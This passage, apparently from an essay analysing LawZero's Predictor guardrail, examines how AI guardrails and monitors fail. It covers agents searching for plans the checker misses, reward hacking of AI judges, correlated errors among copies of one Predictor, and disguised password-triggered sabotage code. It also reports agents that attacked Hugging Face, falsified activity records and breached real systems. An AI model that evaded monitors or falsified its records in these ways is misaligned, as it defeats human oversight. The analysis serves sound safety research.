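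Risks can also add up across agents that each stay within their own limits. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents at one company. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company's limit on exposure to unrecoverable losses was $250,000. When a price alert led many agents to buy at once, checks on single purchases approved everything, and exposure averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit. A shared budget kept exposure at about half the limit in both cases by deducting a cautious estimate of each purchase's unrecoverable loss before allowing the purchase.

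The shared budget allowed only 14% of the purchases in the rush, and ordinary purchases afterwards had to wait for a new budget. Its reliability also depended on accurate estimates of each purchase's risk. When a shared event made all the losses harder to recover, exposure exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the balance still looked safe. A risk budget for LawZero's guardrail would have the same weakness, since it would rely on the Predictor's risk estimates.

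### Searching for a plan that the guardrail misses

Suppose an agent considers 1,000 harmful plans, and the guardrail independently misses 0.1% of them. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.999¹'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Choosing among the plans makes this worse. Suppose the agent also considers 1,000 harmless plans, which the guardrail always passes. The harmless plans succeed 80% of the time, while the harmful ones take shortcuts and succeed 95% of the time. If any harmful plan gets through, a scaffold that picks the plan most likely to succeed will pick a harmful one. The system therefore carries out a harmful plan 63% of the time, even though the guardrail is wrong about only around one plan in 2,000.

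The same thing happens if the scaffold picks the plan with the lowest forecast of harm. Suppose 100 plans all carry a 1% risk, and the Predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. On average, the lowest forecast will be about 0.3%. Searching 10,000 such plans lowers it to about 0.15%, but the chosen plan's true risk is still 1%.

These figures assume that the guardrail's errors are independent. If the guardrail instead had a 0.1% chance of a blind spot covering all 1,000 harmful plans, the chance that any of them passes would be only 0.1%. But an agent that found such a blind spot could use it every time.

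A developer can also build the search into training, by rewarding an agent when an AI judge approves of its work. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) did this with two small models solving school mathematics problems. The judge never saw the correct answers and did not change during training. With one mid-sized judge, the share of the smaller model's answers accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. A larger judge from the same family was harder to fool, but it still accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

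LawZero's rules forbid training the Predictor on the results of its own answers, but they don't stop another company from training its agent on the guardrail's verdicts. That would teach the agent where the guardrail makes mistakes. A contract could forbid this, and operators could also limit how many harmful plans an agent may submit before a person steps in. With a limit of four, the agent has about a 0.4% chance of getting one past a guardrail that misses 0.1% of such plans. The limit helps less if the agent can predict the guardrail's verdicts well enough to do most of its search for a plan that passes before it submits anything.

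### Whether more computing power makes the Predictor safer

Bengio and colleagues claim that the Predictor should become safer as it becomes more capable, if the condition on whole deployments holds. More computing power should bring it closer to the posterior, which isn't shaped by any goal that hiding a risk would serve. This is roughly the opposite of the usual worry about AI, that more capable systems will be more dangerous.

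They add that this changes a familiar problem in machine learning, that a system trained on one set of data may fail on different cases in use. They argue that the posterior is both the target of training and the standard for judging the system in deployment, so the only remaining question is how closely training approaches it.

This claim is stronger than the usual hope that bigger models will be better, because it gives a reason to expect accuracy and safety to improve together. But that link holds partly by definition, because the posterior is only as good as the evidence, which may not reveal a new hazard.

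Suppose criminals invent a new kind of attack after LawZero has collected its data, and a hospital's agent proposes a change that would expose patient records to it. The true chance of a theft is 20% if the agent makes the change and 0.1% if it doesn't. The posterior doesn't account for the attack and gives 0.1% in both cases. More computing power will bring the Predictor's estimate closer to 0.1%, and the change will pass. This Predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem, because the definition of danger also uses the posterior's probabilities.

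Bengio and colleagues expect the posterior to reflect uncertainty when the data say little about a hazard. If the proposed change looked unfamiliar, the posterior might put the chance of a theft at 1% instead of 0.1%, enough to block the change at a threshold of 1. The scaffold could also look up recent security reports and include them in the question. Neither approach helps when the change looks routine and nobody has reported the attack. A guardrail that blocked everything unfamiliar would also stop much of the work people want very capable agents for.

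A real Predictor can also be confidently wrong where the posterior would be uncertain. Bengio and colleagues compare this to established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach untested conditions. They argue that such errors become rarer with training, but "rarer" here means a smaller share of the questions people ask. If a stronger agent proposes more untried actions, the Predictor will face more of the questions on which it is weakest, even though the Predictor itself has not changed.

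The agent may also know something about its action that the Predictor can't work out in time. For example, an agent could write a program that erases a database when it receives a certain 30-character password, and disguise the code that checks for it. The agent knows the password, but the Predictor could try inputs for years without finding it. The ideal posterior would account for every logical consequence of the code, but Bengio and colleagues don't assume that a real Predictor can. The Predictor could still estimate how often agents of this kind hide such code. That estimate would be much the same for every program the agent writes, so the guardrail would tend to block either all of them or none.

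### Checkers that are weaker than the agent

Researchers have begun to measure how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which a guard tries to defeat an opponent, for example by spotting a backdoor that the opponent has hidden in a program. They rated the models' general ability on a scale like the one used in chess, where a side rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. At that gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed between 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game. These estimates assume the best available chain of guards, in which each guard oversees a somewhat stronger model that then becomes the next guard. The 52% figure is for judging debates, where a judge who tossed a coin would be right half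 the time.

In the debates, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more persuasive. In the backdoor game, general ability helped the attackers more than the guards, mostly because it helped attackers write backdoors that worked. Those working backdoors were no harder to spot. The researchers told the models to deceive, and the games were simple, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well a guardrail would work in a hospital.

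Later studies suggest that the gap in ability is only part of the explanation. *FormalJudge* (2026) found that AI judges detected deception less accurately as the deceiving agent became larger. Wang tested the gap's effect more directly and found counterexamples. In one, the judge with the larger advantage over the model being trained was fooled 3.5 times sooner. The judge's accuracy seemed to matter more, but twelve pairs of model and judge were too few to separate the two explanations.

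A checker sometimes fails because it hasn't been told what to look for. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine AI monitors on a task that a twenty-line program could do perfectly. The monitors did far worse than the program, and the more capable ones did no better than the others, though a test of nine models could have detected only a large difference. The same models scored almost 100% when the researchers told them what to compare. Greater knowledge does help on some other tasks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a stronger checker was better at catching errors in open-ended factual answers, but no better than a model of the same size from another family on a broad multiple-choice test.

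These results are mildly encouraging for LawZero. A guardrail that always checks for the right harm may do well against a somewhat stronger agent, particularly on tasks where checking the work is easier than doing it. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges underrate models that are more accurate than the judges. A guardrail with the same bias would block good work because it couldn't recognize why the work was good.

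Developers also have to check whether oversight still works each time they introduce a new agent. If each upgrade carried an independent 5% chance that oversight failed permanently, and developers upgraded four times a year, the chance of keeping control would fall to about half in a little over three years.

### Many copies of one Predictor

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a guardrail to check the same software patch, and each guardrail has a 0.1% chance of missing a fatal flaw in it. If the guardrails are unrelated, an average of one hospital will install the flawed patch. If they are all copies of the same Predictor and get the same information, there is a 99.9% chance that no hospital will install the patch and a 0.1% chance that all will. The average number of failures is one in both cases, but only the shared Predictor could realistically shut down a whole country's hospitals at once.

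This weakens the argument that large harms require many coordinated errors. A harm that needs 1,000 hospitals to make the same mistake may need only one mistake by a Predictor they share. A single correction can also repair every copy, but this helps only if the first hospital to have trouble can warn the others before they install the patch.

Agents also often encounter the same trigger. Mohammadi examined public records of AI agents that encountered the same malicious instruction while doing different tasks. On average, one planted instruction led to the same outside action, such as a payment, in 84% of runs. A guardrail that missed this action once would therefore probably have many chances to miss it again.

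Several honest Predictors can also fail together when each one's answer depends on the others. Suppose two agents at a company have the same secret design, and each proposes to send it to an outsider. Two copies of the Predictor check the proposals at the same time, and the named harm is that the design leaves the company. If each copy predicts that the other proposal will pass, it will forecast nearly the same chance of harm whether or not its own agent goes ahead, because the design will get out anyway. The rise in log-odds is close to zero, so both proposals pass and both forecasts prove correct. If each copy instead predicts that the other proposal will be blocked, it will forecast a much higher chance of harm if its own agent goes ahead, so both guardrails block.

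The evidence doesn't show which of these happens. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned in a similar way. According to Lu and Bengio, it recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then wrote: "Peers doing it. We should continue."

A scaffold that handled both proposals could find the danger by comparing the release of both with the release of neither. This is possible within one company but difficult between competitors. Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single Predictor and leave open whether it holds when several interact. Guardrails are meant to be used widely, so this seems one of the more important gaps in the argument.

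### The cost of checking every action

A guardrail as capable as the agent it checks could easily cost as much to run as the agent, or more. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, checking every action multiplied the number of tokens by about 3.2 in household tasks, and by twice that in office work. With ten named harms, the Predictor would have to make twenty forecasts for each action, and reasoned mode would multiply the work again. Checks also slow the agent down. If each one takes 20 seconds, an agent that takes 500 actions will wait almost three hours.

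Checks that use less reasoning may also be less effective. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five AI supervisors that watched agents at work and could step in. The two that prevented the most damage also reasoned the most, using about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens per check, while another used about 1,000. Five supervisors are too few to show that the extra reasoning caused the better results. One of the top two was a small open model, so good supervision doesn't necessarily require the largest model.

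An operator could save money by checking everything quickly and examining only the suspicious cases in depth. This works if the quick check flags the right cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared fast, inexpensive judges with large language models and found that they mostly made the same mistakes, so combining them gained little. The Predictor's two modes could have a related problem. In the example of the heater with a dusty thermostat, the direct answer was 0.5% and the reasoned answer was 3.1%. A scaffold that used reasoned mode only after a worrying direct answer would skip it whenever the direct answer was falsely reassuring.

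Basing the length of each check on the type of action would be safer. Reading a file rarely needs a long check, whereas deleting a database always does. Fixed rules like these take little compute to apply and are hard to dispute, although an agent may find a harmful use for actions that get only a short check.

### What independent layers add

Lu and Bengio would combine the Predictor with other controls that are at least partly independent, such as limits on the agent's permissions, separate verification and monitoring. If one control misses 10% of dangerous actions and another misses 5%, and their errors are independent, only 0.5% will get past both. If the better control misses only actions that the other also misses, 5% will get past both, so the weaker control adds nothing.

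Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

They measured these correlations for fifteen open models that judged whether statements were true. One method gave an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If one checker missed 10% of dangerous actions and another missed 5%, both would miss about 2.9% at the first correlation and 2.2% at the second, compared with 0.5% if their errors were independent. In their data, using models from different families hardly changed how often both accepted the same false statement, and the models' accuracy mattered more. They also cite a study in which nine leading AI judges together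 provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

The problem may be growing, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A Predictor trained to explain text might make different mistakes from a model trained to imitate it, which would make the two a useful pair. But they would learn from much of the same text, and nobody can measure how correlated their mistakes are until a Predictor exists.

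Shared mistakes are also hard to find without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking two models about opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they certainly share an error. But the test misses a shared error if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. The Predictor's training penalises inconsistent answers, so the test would probably miss most of its remaining errors.

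Adding a safeguard that works differently from an AI judge should help more than adding another AI judge. Access controls that prevent an agent from deleting backups work even if every forecast is wrong. *FormalJudge* reports that a small language model combined with formal verification detected deception by a much larger agent better than ordinary AI judges did, and that its advantage grew as the agents got larger. Formal verification needs a precise statement of what to check, so it suits some parts of an agent's work better than others.

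Even very different controls can fail together if they rely on the same false information. The agents in the OpenAI incident developed ways to make the activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. A guardrail that read those records would forecast the effects of the wrong command. Lu and Bengio therefore propose a monitor outside the agent's control. It would receive copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel and report to people by a separate route.

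In another case they describe, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected. A Predictor given the same description would probably have forecast no harm to anyone outside the test. A simple program that tried to reach the internet from those machines before each test would have exposed the error.
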